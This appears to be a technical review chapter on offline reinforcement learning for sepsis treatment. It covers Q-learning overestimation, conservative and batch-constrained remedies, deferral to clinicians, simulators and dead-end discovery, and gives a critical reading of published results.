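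The developers estimated the policy's value at 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. If that estimate is right, fewer than 8% of patients would die under the policy, about half the 16.4% who did die. But the estimate depends heavily on how the developers reweighted the records. The ARISE FLUIDS trial tested a similar shift from fluid to vasopressors and found no fall in mortality.

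They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommended doses. Vasopressor doses matched 58% of the time and fluid doses 36%. But patients were on vasopressors only 17% of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points come from times when the patient was getting no vasopressor, and patients who don't need the drug tend to survive anyway.

### Replacing the clusters with a neural network

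Clustering treats everyone in a group as the same patient. Raghu and colleagues instead trained a neural network that takes a patient's 48 numbers and returns a Q-value for each of the 25 treatments. This is *deep Q-learning*. Training adjusts the network to make the following as small as possible, on average over the recorded steps:

[ r + γ × highest Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]²

Q⁻ is an older copy of the network that the researchers update only occasionally. Without this copy, each adjustment to the network would also move its training target.

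Two changes to the basic method affect the network's advice. First, the network calculates Q as the sum of two parts, one for how well the patient is doing and one for how much the treatment adds, so that a healthy patient doesn't make every treatment look good. Second, training uses *double* Q-learning, in which the current network picks the best next treatment and the older copy estimates its value. If the current network overrates a treatment by chance, the copy may not have the same error.

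The resulting policy recommended vasopressors sparingly, much as the doctors did, whereas the AI Clinician would have nearly doubled the time patients spent on them. Both systems learned from septic patients in MIMIC-III, using 48 variables, four-hour steps and 25 treatments, and two researchers worked on both. The difference in vasopressor recommendations apparently came from their different rewards and learning methods.

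### Why the highest estimate is often wrong

A network returns a Q-value for every treatment, including those that no doctor has ever tried in a similar patient. Even with a simple table of counts, a rare treatment can look best by luck, as in the first section's example with three patients, and the risk grows with the number of rare treatments. Suppose that 420 patients were in the same state, that survival earns +1 and death −1, and that the outcome follows directly from the treatment:

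| Treatment | Patients | True survival | True Q | Survivors in the records | Estimated Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 400 | 80% | 0.60 | 318 | 0.59 |
| A | 5 | 70% | 0.40 | 3 | 0.20 |
| B | 5 | 70% | 0.40 | 5 | 1.00 |
| C | 5 | 70% | 0.40 | 4 | 0.60 |
| D | 5 | 70% | 0.40 | 2 | −0.20 |

The estimates for the four rare treatments average 0.40, which is exactly right. But the program picks the treatment with the highest estimate, which is B. It predicts that everyone will live, when deaths would actually rise from 20% to 30%.

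This can easily happen by chance. The chance that all five patients survive on a given rare treatment is 0.7⁵, or 17%. With four rare treatments, the chance that at least one has no deaths is 52%, and with 24 it is 99%. A cut-off of five observations, like the AI Clinician's, would not exclude B. Double Q-learning wouldn't help much, because both copies of the network learn from the same five survivors.

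The same thing happens when researchers choose between models. The AI Clinician's developers trained 500 versions and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. That version's estimate is likely to be high partly by chance, so they needed separate hospitals to test it.

### Restricting and penalising rare treatments

The most direct remedy is to forbid treatments that doctors rarely chose. Let μ(a | s) be the probability that doctors give treatment a in state s. *Batch-constrained* Q-learning replaces the usual target with

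r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′) among treatments with μ(a′ | s′) ≥ ε.

Some versions compare each treatment's share with that of the most common treatment instead of using a fixed ε. In the table, each rare treatment has a share of 1.2%, so a threshold of 5% leaves only the usual dose. The restriction has to apply during learning as well as to the final choice, because otherwise B's false value of 1.00 still spreads to earlier states. A threshold on the share can also mislead, because in a state with 40 patients, a treatment with a 5% share was given to only two people. It makes sense to require a minimum number of patients too.

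*Conservative Q-learning* keeps every treatment available but lowers the values of those with little support. It adds a penalty to the squared error:

½ × average of [ r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + α × average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The sum runs over all treatments a′, so the logarithm is large when any treatment has a high value. To keep the penalty small, the program has to lower high values in general while keeping up the values of treatments that doctors actually gave. For a one-step problem like the table, the solution is

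Q(a) = estimate(a) − α × [ p(a) / μ(a) − 1 ],

where p(a) is exp Q(a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all treatments. The penalty therefore grows as a treatment gets rarer. With α = 0.05, B falls from 1.00 to about 0.13 and the usual dose rises to about 0.62, so the program chooses the usual dose. However, the penalty would fall just as hard on a rare treatment that really did save everyone. A larger α makes the policy safer and also closer to a copy of the doctors.

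*Implicit Q-learning* avoids asking about treatments that aren't in the records. It learns a separate value V(s) for each state by comparing it with Q for the treatments that patients actually received. If u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the error to minimise is

τ × u² when u is positive, and (1 − τ) × u² when u is negative.

With τ = 0.8, a treatment that did better than V pulls V up four times as hard as one equally far below pulls it down. V therefore lies between the average and the maximum. The program then trains Q towards r + γ × V(s′). In the table, V is about 0.60 because the 400 other patients outweigh the five lucky survivors, whereas ordinary Q-learning would pass 1.00 back to the previous state. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest recorded value and the problem returns. Q is still a guess for untried treatments, so the program can't safely choose the treatment with the highest Q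 at the end.

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds a penalty for unfamiliar cases to this method and calls the idea *geometric pessimism*. For each recorded step, the program measures the average distance to the 10 most similar combinations of state and treatment. The closest 30% of steps get no penalty. For the others, U is the distance beyond that cut-off, divided by a measure of how much distances typically vary, and the program subtracts

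λ × [ 2 − 1.5 / (1 + U) ] × U

from the reward. It can calculate all of these penalties before training starts, so the method is about as fast as implicit Q-learning.

On MIMIC-III sepsis data, the new policy agreed with doctors 64.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% for ordinary implicit Q-learning. On average, its treatments scored 0.014 higher than the doctors', while those chosen by ordinary implicit Q-learning scored 0.017 lower. These scores are the learned Q-values, so they are not an independent test of the treatments. Wanjari did not run conservative Q-learning on the sepsis data, so it is unknown whether it would do better there than the new policy.

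Using distance has a more basic problem. The method comes with a proof that a large enough penalty makes every estimate a lower bound on the true value, but the proof assumes that the estimates are accurate for the recorded cases. Treatment B violates that assumption, since its estimate is far too high even though its five patients are in the records. Distance also depends on the patient, so the method penalizes the estimate for someone with unusual blood results even if the doctor gave the standard dose.

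### Leaving most decisions to the doctor

Another way to limit the damage is to give advice less often. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) built this into PROP-RL, a general procedure for learning policies from hospital records. They tried it on loop diuretics, which make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, in hospital patients who needed oxygen. These weren't sepsis patients, and the only decision, made once a day, was whether to give the drug.

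The data came from 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The researchers developed the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019. PROP-RL has five steps:

1. Divide the development data into training and validation patients in 10 different random ways.
2. Build many candidate sets of states, with 20 to 160 states each, and check that patients move between them.
3. Estimate how often doctors give the drug in each state, and check that this reproduces the observed mortality.
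4. Learn policies with a batch constraint and a penalty for uncertain combinations, and choose the settings that do best across all 10 divisions. Then let the policy defer to the doctor in "unimportant" states, where neither choice seems to affect the outcome much.
5. Test the final policy once on the 2019 patients.

The final version had 60 states. It deferred to doctors in 36, recommended the majority's choice in 22 and went against the majority in the other two. In those two states, doctors gave the drug about a third of the time and the policy always gave it. The policy differed from the doctor on about 7% of patient-days, half of them in those two states.

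Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, but the 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, so there may be no benefit. Among patients who passed through either of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2% (interval 0.4 to 2.8 points). These patients were slightly older and had mildly impaired kidneys, which may be why their doctors held back. If the doctors were also responding to something the records don't show, the estimated benefit could be wrong.

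The policy could be evaluated largely because it deferred to the doctors. No policy without deferral reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation patients, whereas the final policy, which deferred, reached 3,168 out of 6,805. This is partly because a policy that mostly follows the doctors is easy to evaluate, and the effective sample size for the disputed states was lower, at 550 out of 2,152. The results also depended on how the data were divided. In the worst case, a policy that deferred but relied on a single division of the data and a single set of states had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, which was higher than the doctors'.

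The deferral rule alone doesn't protect against estimates that look good only by chance. It keeps the states in which one choice looks much better than the other, and chance produces such gaps most easily where there are few patients. PROP-RL relies on its batch constraint and uncertainty penalty to guard against this. Each of its states also contained several thousand patient-days, with only two treatments to compare, which helps.

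### Letting a language model propose the doses

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used a language model to keep the policy close to what doctors do. In their system, R-LLMC, a small language model trained to imitate doctors' choices reads the patient's measurements as text and gives a probability for each of the 25 treatments. The system draws eight treatments at random according to these probabilities. A separate network, trained with implicit Q-learning, discards candidates on which its two internal estimates disagree too much, unless this would leave none, and then picks the remaining candidate with the highest value.

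This gives an exact formula for the final policy. If the treatments are ranked from worst to best, the probability that the system chooses treatment a is

F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸,

where F(a) is the language model's total probability for a and everything ranked below it, and F⁻(a) leaves out a itself. Suppose the top-ranked treatment is one that the language model would propose 10% of the time. The system then chooses it with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%. So the policy can move a long way from the doctors even though it only chooses among treatments the language model proposes. A top-ranked treatment with a 1% probability would still get through 8% of the time.

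The researchers trained the system on 4,043 patients from MIMIC-III and tested it on 500 others. They estimated each policy's value in two ways, counting survival as +1 and death as −1 before discounting. *Fitted Q evaluation* uses another network to predict the value. The *doubly robust* estimate corrects that prediction with recorded outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose care resembled the policy's choices.

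| Policy | Fitted Q estimate | Doubly robust estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as modelled | 0.567 | 0.667 | 500 |
| Ordinary network imitating doctors | 0.583 | −0.481 | 2.5 |
| R-LLMC | 0.685 | 0.881 | 1.9 |
| R-LLMC with an ordinary network proposing | 0.711 | 0.880 | 1.5 |
| Highest value among all 25 treatments | 0.684 | 0.931 | 1.1 |

R-LLMC's doubly robust estimate was 0.214 above the doctors' (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), but this is weak evidence of an improvement because the effective sample size was 1.9 patients out of 500. The second row also shows that the doubly robust estimates are unreliable. A network trained to imitate the doctors should score about the same as they do, but its estimate was −0.481. The estimate for random treatment was −1.498, below the lowest possible value. The interval for R-LLMC leaves out some of this uncertainty because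 Pei and colleagues kept the fitted networks fixed when they calculated it.

The language model doesn't seem to be responsible for the gain either, since the researchers acknowledge that an ordinary network did as well in its place. The language model's advantage is that doctors can read its inputs and get a written justification for each dose from another model. That model writes the justification only after the system has chosen the dose, so the text describes the patient but doesn't explain the choice.

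They also tested the system on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, keeping the language model but retraining the other networks. This test covered only vasopressors, and all policies were constrained to stay closer to local practice. The estimated gain over doctors was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

### Running the policies in a simulator

Researchers can find out what a policy does by running it in a simulator. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from MIMIC-III for comparing learning methods. They fitted a separate model to each of 770 septic patients. Each model consists of equations for how six measurements change over time, plus a neural network that corrects the equations to fit the patient's record. A policy can set the oxygen, vasopressor and fluid doses, and the simulator calculates how the patient responds.

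To test offline learning, the researchers first trained a policy for each simulated patient by trial and error. They recorded five runs of each patient's policy, with small random changes to the doses, and gave only these records to three offline methods. They then ran the policies these methods learned on 10 simulated patients. The table gives the average modified SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, after 96 hours. Lower scores are better.

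| Method | Trained on that patient's records | Trained on 100 other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that produced the records | 5.2 | – |
| Deep Q-learning | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning with an extra penalty far from the data | 5.8 | 7.1 |

The conservative methods beat ordinary deep Q-learning, which also strayed furthest from the recorded combinations of state and treatment. This is good evidence that overestimation does harm and that the penalties reduce it, although 10 patients is a small sample. None of the methods matched the policy that had produced their data. The results in the left-hand column also can't be achieved in practice, because they require a model fitted to the patient's whole stay before treatment begins.

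Simulators are most useful for catching failures, because a method that can't learn a good policy in a simplified world with known rules is unlikely to do better on a ward. For example, tests in the diabetes simulator in the previous section revealed the damage from four-hour averages, which didn't show up in the estimates from records.

Success is much harder to interpret, because the simulator is built from the records. Each patient received only one course of treatment, so researchers can check the model's predictions for that course but not for the alternatives a new policy would choose. If doctors gave more vasopressor to patients who were already dying, the model may learn that the drug is harmful. Wang and colleagues say that MedGym can't establish how patients would respond to other treatments, and that researchers shouldn't use it to predict real treatment effects.

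MedGym's design makes this especially important for sepsis. Its six measurements cover oxygen (two of them), bilirubin, a coma score, urine output and lactate, but not blood pressure, which is the main reason for giving a vasopressor. In the built-in equations, vasopressors raise lactate and reduce urine, while fluid lowers lactate and improves both urine and oxygen. The reward also subtracts points for vasopressor use, on top of a modified SOFA score that already rises with the dose. The neural network can correct the equations to some extent, but it can't add a benefit that wouldn't show up in any of the six measurements. A policy could therefore score well by giving plenty of fluid and little vasopressor, the opposite of what the AI Clinician advised, but that score wouldn't justify treating a patient that way.

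## Defining dead-end states and computing the risk of reaching them

Fatemi and colleagues developed dead-end discovery (DeD) to warn against dangerous treatments. For each treatment, it estimates the chance that the patient will die even if doctors do everything right afterwards, and flags the treatment when that chance is high.

### From video games to hospital records

The idea of a dead-end comes from research on safe exploration. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) examines problems such as the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a program can make a fatal mistake some time before the game ends. A character that steps off a bridge may fall for a random number of time steps, during which no button has any effect. A program that learns by trial and error wastes that time and gets no signal when it makes the mistake.

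This is worst when fatal mistakes are common and the first reward is far away. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020) call this the bridge effect in *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application on the same theory. In such problems, a program that moves at random is more likely to enter a dead end than to reach a reward. To reduce this risk, their program learns how dangerous each move is and tries the dangerous ones less often. It still tries them sometimes because it has to keep exploring.

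An algorithm that learns only from existing hospital records cannot explore. Fatemi and colleagues kept most of the mathematics of a rule for exploration but used it to flag risky treatments and hopeless states in those records. The rule's original purpose helps explain some of its odd features.

### Dead-end and rescue states

Every record ends in a terminal state, either death or recovery. A *dead-end state* is an earlier state from which the patient is certain to die, whatever treatment they get. A *rescue state* is a state from which the right treatments are certain to lead to recovery.

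In a dead-end state every treatment fails, so the patient can only die or move to another dead-end state. A rescue state requires only one treatment that works at each step, so a patient in one can still die from bad treatment. Most patients are presumably in neither kind of state, such as one in which the best possible care would save 80% of patients.

The word "whatever" makes the first definition strict. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) separates states that are dead ends under one policy from those that are dead ends under every policy. If all 80 patients in some state died, that state may have been a dead end only under the policy their doctors followed. To find the states that are dead ends under every policy, one has to compute the highest chance of success any policy could achieve from each state and check whether it is zero.

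### Two decision problems with one reward each

Fatemi and colleagues do this with two copies of the treatment problem. Both have the same states, treatments and transition probabilities as the original, and only the rewards differ:

- In the first, the reward is −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step. Q_D is the Q-function of the best policy for this problem.
- In the second, the reward is +1 when the patient recovers and 0 at every other step. Q_R is the Q-function of the best policy here.

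The discount factor is 1 in both problems, so later rewards count in full. In the first problem, every patient who dies has a return of −1 and every survivor has a return of 0, so the average return is minus the probability of death. Therefore, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after giving treatment a in state s, and 1 + Q_D(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of survival.

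With discounting, the values could no longer be read as probabilities of death. If γ were 0.99 per four-hour step, a death at the end of 18 steps would count as −0.99¹⁷, or −0.84, so a dead-end state three days before death would appear to offer a 16% chance of survival. A treatment that only postponed death would also look safer than one that didn't.

If every patient either dies or recovers, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D, so the second problem adds no information in theory. In practice, researchers have to estimate both functions, and two separately trained networks may make different errors. Fatemi and colleagues use Q_R to confirm the warnings from Q_D.

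### Splitting the risk into three parts

With a discount factor of 1, the Bellman equation for the first problem is

Q_D(s, a) = average of [ r + highest Q_D(s′, a′) over all treatments a′ ].

Four things can happen after a treatment:

| Next state | Reward r | Best value from there | Contribution to −Q_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dead-end state | 0 | −1 | P_D, the probability of reaching one |
| Death | −1 | 0 | F_D, the probability of immediate death |
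| Recovery | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Any other state | 0 | Above −1, up to 0 | M_D |

Adding up the last column gives

−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D.

M_D is the probability that the patient first reaches a state where there is still hope, and later dies despite the best possible care.

The first row relies on dead-end states having a value of exactly −1, because, by definition, every patient in them dies. Conversely, any state with a value of −1 is a dead end. Q_D is an average of numbers that are never below −1, so it can equal −1 only if every possible outcome has a value of −1. If even the best treatment in a state has that value, each possible next state must be either death or another state with a value of −1. The same argument applies to that next state, and so on until the patient dies.

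Suppose a doctor can choose between two treatments. Treatment A leads to a dead-end state with probability 0.6, to immediate death with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a treatable state in which 20% of patients die even with the best care. Treatment B leads to a dead-end state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the same treatable state.

| | P_D | F_D | M_D | Risk of death, −Q_D | Best chance of survival, 1 + Q_D |
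|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

### Treatment security and the six-part theorem

*Treatment security* limits how often a policy may choose a dangerous treatment. If a treatment leads to a dead-end state or immediate death with probability λ or more, the policy may choose it with probability 1 − λ at most:

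if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ.

Here π(s, a) is the policy's probability of choosing treatment a in state s. For A, P_D + F_D is 0.7, so a secure policy chooses A at most 30% of the time. The limit for B is 90%.

Nobody can apply this directly without knowing which states are dead ends. Fatemi and colleagues therefore replace it with a cap that depends only on Q_D:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

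M_D can't be negative, so −Q_D is at least as large as P_D + F_D, and the cap is at least as strict as the security rule. In the example, the caps are 24% for A and 72% for B.

The theorem behind the method has six parts:

1. Q_D is −1 exactly when the treatment is certain to lead to a dead-end state or immediate death. This follows from the argument about averages above.
2. Q_R is 1 exactly when the treatment is certain to lead to a rescue state or immediate recovery. The argument is the same, with the best outcome in place of the worst.
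3. One threshold between −1 and 0 separates the treatments in part 1 from all others, in every state. With a finite number of states and treatments, there is a lowest value of Q_D above −1, and the threshold can sit there.
4. A threshold between 0 and 1 does the same for Q_R and the treatments in part 2.
5. Any policy that keeps to the cap 1 + Q_D satisfies treatment security, because M_D only makes the cap stricter.
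6. If a policy chooses each treatment with probability Q_R or more, then a treatment that leads to a rescue state or immediate recovery with probability λ gets chosen at least that often.

Parts 3 and 4 are the basis for raising flags, but they don't determine the threshold. The proof allows it to be as low as −0.999. The proof also needs an extra assumption when states come from a neural network, because the chance of survival can then fall gradually to zero without a gap. Researchers have to choose thresholds from data, and a flag at −0.7 would include patients who could still have a 30% chance of survival.

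### When no policy can keep to the caps

The caps in the example add up to 0.96, but a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, because the doctor always chooses one of the treatments (giving no drug counts as one). So no policy can satisfy both caps. The theorem is still correct, because it establishes only that a policy within the caps is secure, not that such a policy exists.

Here the caps are stricter than the security rule requires, because they also subtract M_D, the deaths that even the best later care couldn't prevent. The rule allows up to 30% for A and 90% for B, which add up to more than 100%, so a policy can satisfy both limits. In a sicker patient, the rule may be impossible to follow. If there are only two treatments and each leads to a dead-end state 70% of the time, neither may be chosen more than 30% of the time, so their probabilities can total at most 60%.

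Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri deal with this by dividing each cap by the sum of all the caps. In the example, that gives 25% for A and 75% for B, slightly above the caps but within the security rule. Always giving B would save up to 72% of patients, but this mixture would save at most 0.25 × 24% + 0.75 × 72% = 60%. The cap forbids always giving B because B is somewhat dangerous, even though A is far more dangerous. An exploring program has a reason to keep trying A, but a doctor who believes these numbers does not. It makes more sense to use the numbers to warn the doctor that A is 48 percentage points riskier than B.

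Security is also a weak guarantee when there are many treatments. Suppose each of the usual 25 treatments leaves a 10% chance of survival. A policy that chooses among them at random gives each a probability of 4%, below its cap of 10%. This policy is secure even though at least 90% of the patients die.

In a dead-end state every cap is 0, so no policy can satisfy the caps. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's program then picks a move at random, which is harmless in a game because all moves are equally hopeless. For a dying patient, treatments still differ in how much pain they cause and how much time they leave, but the rewards here reflect only death and recovery. The estimate may also be wrong. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the method on its own to deny a patient treatment, and that even their most serious flag does not prove that a patient has reached a dead end.

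### Life-Gate, a problem with known dead ends

Fatemi and colleagues built a small grid puzzle called Life-Gate to check the theory in a case where they knew the answer. At each step, a program moves a marker up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. The program has to get the marker around a wall to a "life gate" while avoiding the "death gates". In some areas, the marker has a 40% chance at each step of drifting right, whatever move the program chose.

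The area beyond the wall is a dead-end zone. Whatever the program does there, the marker moves right with probability 0.7 and stays put with probability 0.3 until it reaches a death gate. This takes about seven steps on average from five squares away. The program's input includes the marker's position but not the zones, so it doesn't indicate when the program's moves no longer have any effect.

The researchers trained Q_D and Q_R by ordinary Q-learning and stopped a little early so that some errors remained. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most of the dead-end zone from the rest of the grid. The method missed some squares in the top row of the zone, and Q_R gave a false alarm in one corner. A threshold of −0.2 gave an earlier warning, while there was still time to turn back.

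Life-Gate confirms that Q-learning can find dead ends that give no signal of their own. However, the program could try any move from any position as often as it needed to, and only the marker's position mattered, neither of which is true of intensive-care records.

### Does it take less data to avoid bad treatments?

If the transition probabilities were known, Q_D could be computed without further data. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) computes the same kind of quantity for ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark model built from about 17,000 patient records. It uses a program called a model checker to find the highest survival probability that any policy could achieve in the model. The result is exact for the model, but the model's probabilities are estimated from records. Gross also trained a policy that reached this maximum but relied mostly on the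 patient's earlier doses instead of the patient's changing condition, which is a doubtful basis for choosing treatment.

For real patients, the probabilities are unknown, so Q_D has to be estimated from data. Fatemi and colleagues claim that this is "an exponentially smaller problem" than finding the best policy. The claim seems wrong at first, because Q_D assumes the best possible later care. Its exact value for treatment A therefore depends on what the best treatment in the treatable state would achieve. Anyone who knew Q_D exactly could also follow the best policy for survival by always picking the treatment with the highest value. Fatemi and colleagues even train their networks with double Q-learning, the method Raghu and colleagues used to recommend doses, which can overrate rare treatments.

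Their mathematical result allows for rough estimates. Suppose the program has learned the correct value of −1 for dead-end states but has only a rough estimate, somewhere between −1 and 0, for the treatable state. An estimate of 0 gives caps of 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B, while an estimate of −1 gives caps of 0 for both. The caps satisfy the security rule in either case, because an error in the estimate affects only the M_D part. The program needs accurate values only for dead-end states, and those values depend only on death and on other dead-end states.

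The proof sets three conditions. Estimates for dead-end states must be exactly −1, no estimate may be above 0, and no estimate may be higher than the one the Bellman equation gives from the estimates one step later. A program that keeps a separate value for each state and treatment can meet them by starting every value at −1 and using the records to raise it. But any treatment missing from the records then stays at −1, as if it led to certain death. In the exploration version, values start at 0, which Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call a "presumption of innocence". That is reasonable for a program that will soon try the move and correct the value. With fixed records, an untried treatment would stay at 0 and always look perfectly safe. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that the third condition may fail with neural networks, and that overestimating even one value breaks it.

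"Exponentially" overstates the reduction for most practical purposes. The number of possible courses of treatment grows exponentially with the number of steps, but ordinary Q-learning keeps one value for each combination of state and treatment, not one for each course. If 50 of the AI Clinician's 750 states were dead ends, the number of values that had to be accurate would fall by a factor of 15, from 18,750 to 1,250. The reduction would be exponential only if every possible patient history counted as a separate state.

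The remaining values are also among the hardest to learn, since a state is a dead end only if *every* treatment fails. Suppose the 80 patients in the state where everyone died had received only three of the 25 treatments. Even for the care they received, the true survival rate could be as high as 3.7% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The records contain no data on the other 22 treatments in that state. Because a state's value is that of its best treatment, the program classifies the state as perfectly safe if the values of those 22 treatments start at 0, and as a dead end if they start at −1.

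A less ambitious warning requires only an estimate of how often patients die after each treatment under usual later care, for which the records contain outcomes. Fatemi and colleagues point out that the true value of any policy meets the third condition, so caps calculated this way are still secure. They are also stricter. If half the patients in the treatable state die under usual care, instead of 20%, the risk after A rises from 0.76 to 0.85 and the risk after B from 0.28 to 0.55. The program no longer has to take a maximum over later treatments, which removes one source of overestimation.

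Estimating a state's risk under the policy being followed overstates the danger wherever better care is possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) therefore identifies dead ends by the value of the safest possible later policy, rather than the policy its program uses for its main task. But that program can learn how to recover by exploring, which researchers working from hospital records can't do.

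### Judging treatments by their worst outcomes

Q_D is an average over possible outcomes. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argue in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an average can be too optimistic when mistakes are fatal. Their method, distributional dead-end discovery (DistDeD), estimates the whole distribution of returns for each treatment and evaluates the treatment by the worst part of that distribution.

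The *value at risk* at level α is the highest return within the worst fraction α of outcomes. The *conditional value at risk*, CVaR, is the average return within that fraction. Suppose there are ten equally likely returns: −0.9, −0.7 and eight of −0.1. Their average is −0.24. With α = 0.2, the value at risk is −0.7, and CVaR is the average of the two worst returns, −0.8.

The average of the worst part can't be higher than the overall average, so

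−CVaR ≥ −Q_D ≥ P_D + F_D.

A policy that keeps to the cap 1 + CVaR is therefore also secure. The method has four steps:

1. Train one network for each of the two decision problems. Each network takes a state and a fraction between 0 and 1, and gives the return at that point of the distribution for every treatment. A fraction of 0.5 gives the median, for example.
2. During training, add the penalty from conservative Q-learning, which pushes down the values of treatments with little support in the records.
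3. After training, draw 1,000 returns for each treatment, sort them and average the lowest. With α = 0.35, this means the lowest 350.
4. Flag a treatment if CVaR is below a chosen threshold in both problems. Flag a state if the median CVaR across all treatments is below both thresholds.

The original method also flags states using the median across treatments, which sensibly avoids relying on extreme estimates. But this departs from the definition of a dead end, in which even the *best* treatment fails. If 13 of the 25 treatments are deadly and the other 12 would save the patient, the median treatment is deadly, so the method flags the state.

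Killian and colleagues compared DistDeD with the original method in Life-Gate, after training both on a million random moves. They then ran two bad routes through the dead-end zone 10,000 times, with random variation. On average, DistDeD warned three steps earlier. It also warned earlier in patient records.

These earlier warnings probably owe little to the focus on worst cases. With the rewards used here and no discounting, a patient's true return can only be −1 or 0. If the risk of death is p, then

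CVaR = −p / α when p is below α, and −1 otherwise.

A correct CVaR is therefore just the average risk on a stretched scale. For treatments A and B, with risks of 0.76 and 0.28, the caps become:

| α | Cap on A | Cap on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary average) | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In Life-Gate, Killian and colleagues set α to 0.1 and the threshold to −0.5. With exact estimates, these settings would raise an alarm when the risk of death reached 5%. The original method's threshold was −0.15, or a 15% risk. An alarm set at 5% will go off sooner, and the original method could have used that setting too, but it would have raised more false alarms.

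The networks don't learn exact distributions, so DistDeD could still be better in practice. In patient records, it separated survivors from non-survivors better than the original method across all thresholds, so a lower alarm threshold can't explain the improvement. But most of that improvement also appeared when the researchers added the conservative penalty to the original method.

CVaR also doesn't account for how few records there are. The distribution describes how outcomes vary between similar patients, so it can be the same for a state with five patients as for one with 5,000. If everyone who received a rare treatment happened to recover, the estimated CVaR could be 0. Only the conservative penalty guards against that error.

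## What dead-end identification has found in patient records

Researchers know which squares are dead ends in the Life-Gate puzzle, but in hospital records they can see only who died, so they judge a dead-end flag by whether the patient survived. This tests how well the method predicts death, but not whether anything could have prevented it. Three studies have reported such tests, all on patients with sepsis or septic shock at the same Boston hospital.

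### The first results, from MIMIC-III

Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 (9.6%) died. The records covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour windows with 44 measurements. Treatments were grouped into the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They kept 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors for testing.

They trained three neural networks:

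- The state network condenses the patient's measurements and treatments so far into 64 numbers, much as Sun and Tang's does.
- The D-network takes those numbers and estimates Q_D for each of the 25 treatments.
- The R-network does the same for Q_R.

A treatment gets a red flag if its Q_D is −0.25 or lower and its Q_R is 0.75 or lower. The thresholds for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a state, the researchers apply the same thresholds to the median of the 25 values from each network.

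Taken literally, a Q_D of −0.25 means that the best possible care would still save three in four patients, which is far from a dead end. The researchers chose the thresholds because they separated survivors from non-survivors well among the test patients, so the error rates on those same patients are probably a little too low.

The values can't be read literally. Deaths are rare in the data, so the researchers added two extra final steps from non-survivors to every training batch of 62 ordinary steps. By a rough calculation, the networks were trained on each of those steps up to seven times as often as on any other. If the factor is five and 10% of patients die right after some treatment, the death rate for that treatment in the training batches is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 36%. But overestimation, the usual fault of Q-learning, makes patients look safer. A value of −0.25 is best understood as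 a risk score on an arbitrary scale.

The study gives flag rates at fixed times before the end of the record, counting only patients whose records go back that far. The percentages for non-survivors are consistent with groups of 185 patients at 48 hours, 246 at 24 hours and 269 at 8 hours. The number of survivors included at each time is unclear, so the survivor counts below are upper limits that assume all 2,660 were included.

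| Hours before the end | Non-survivors in a red-flag state | Survivors in a red-flag state | Non-survivors on a red-flag treatment | Survivors on a red-flag treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 5 (2.7%) | At most 6 (0.2%) | 5 (2.7%) | At most 19 (0.7%) |
| 24 | 26 (10.6%) | At most 3 (0.1%) | 30 (12.2%) | At most 17 (0.6%) |
| 8 | 48 (17.8%) | At most 6 (0.2%) | 36 (13.4%) | At most 17 (0.6%) |

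The best-known finding is that 2.7% of non-survivors were flagged as being in a dead end 48 hours before death. That is about five people, and as many as six survivors may also have been flagged at that point. The flags were much more reliable at 24 hours, but 220 of the 246 non-survivors didn't have one.

Doctors can't use these rates directly because they don't know when a patient is 24 hours from the end of the record. The system would also check each patient every four hours, and each check could raise a false alarm. Longer-lasting flags were more informative. About 32.6% of non-survivors had a red flag for more than eight hours at a stretch, compared with 0.5% of survivors. If those percentages refer to the whole test set, they represent 92 non-survivors and 13 survivors, so about one in eight patients with such a flag survived.

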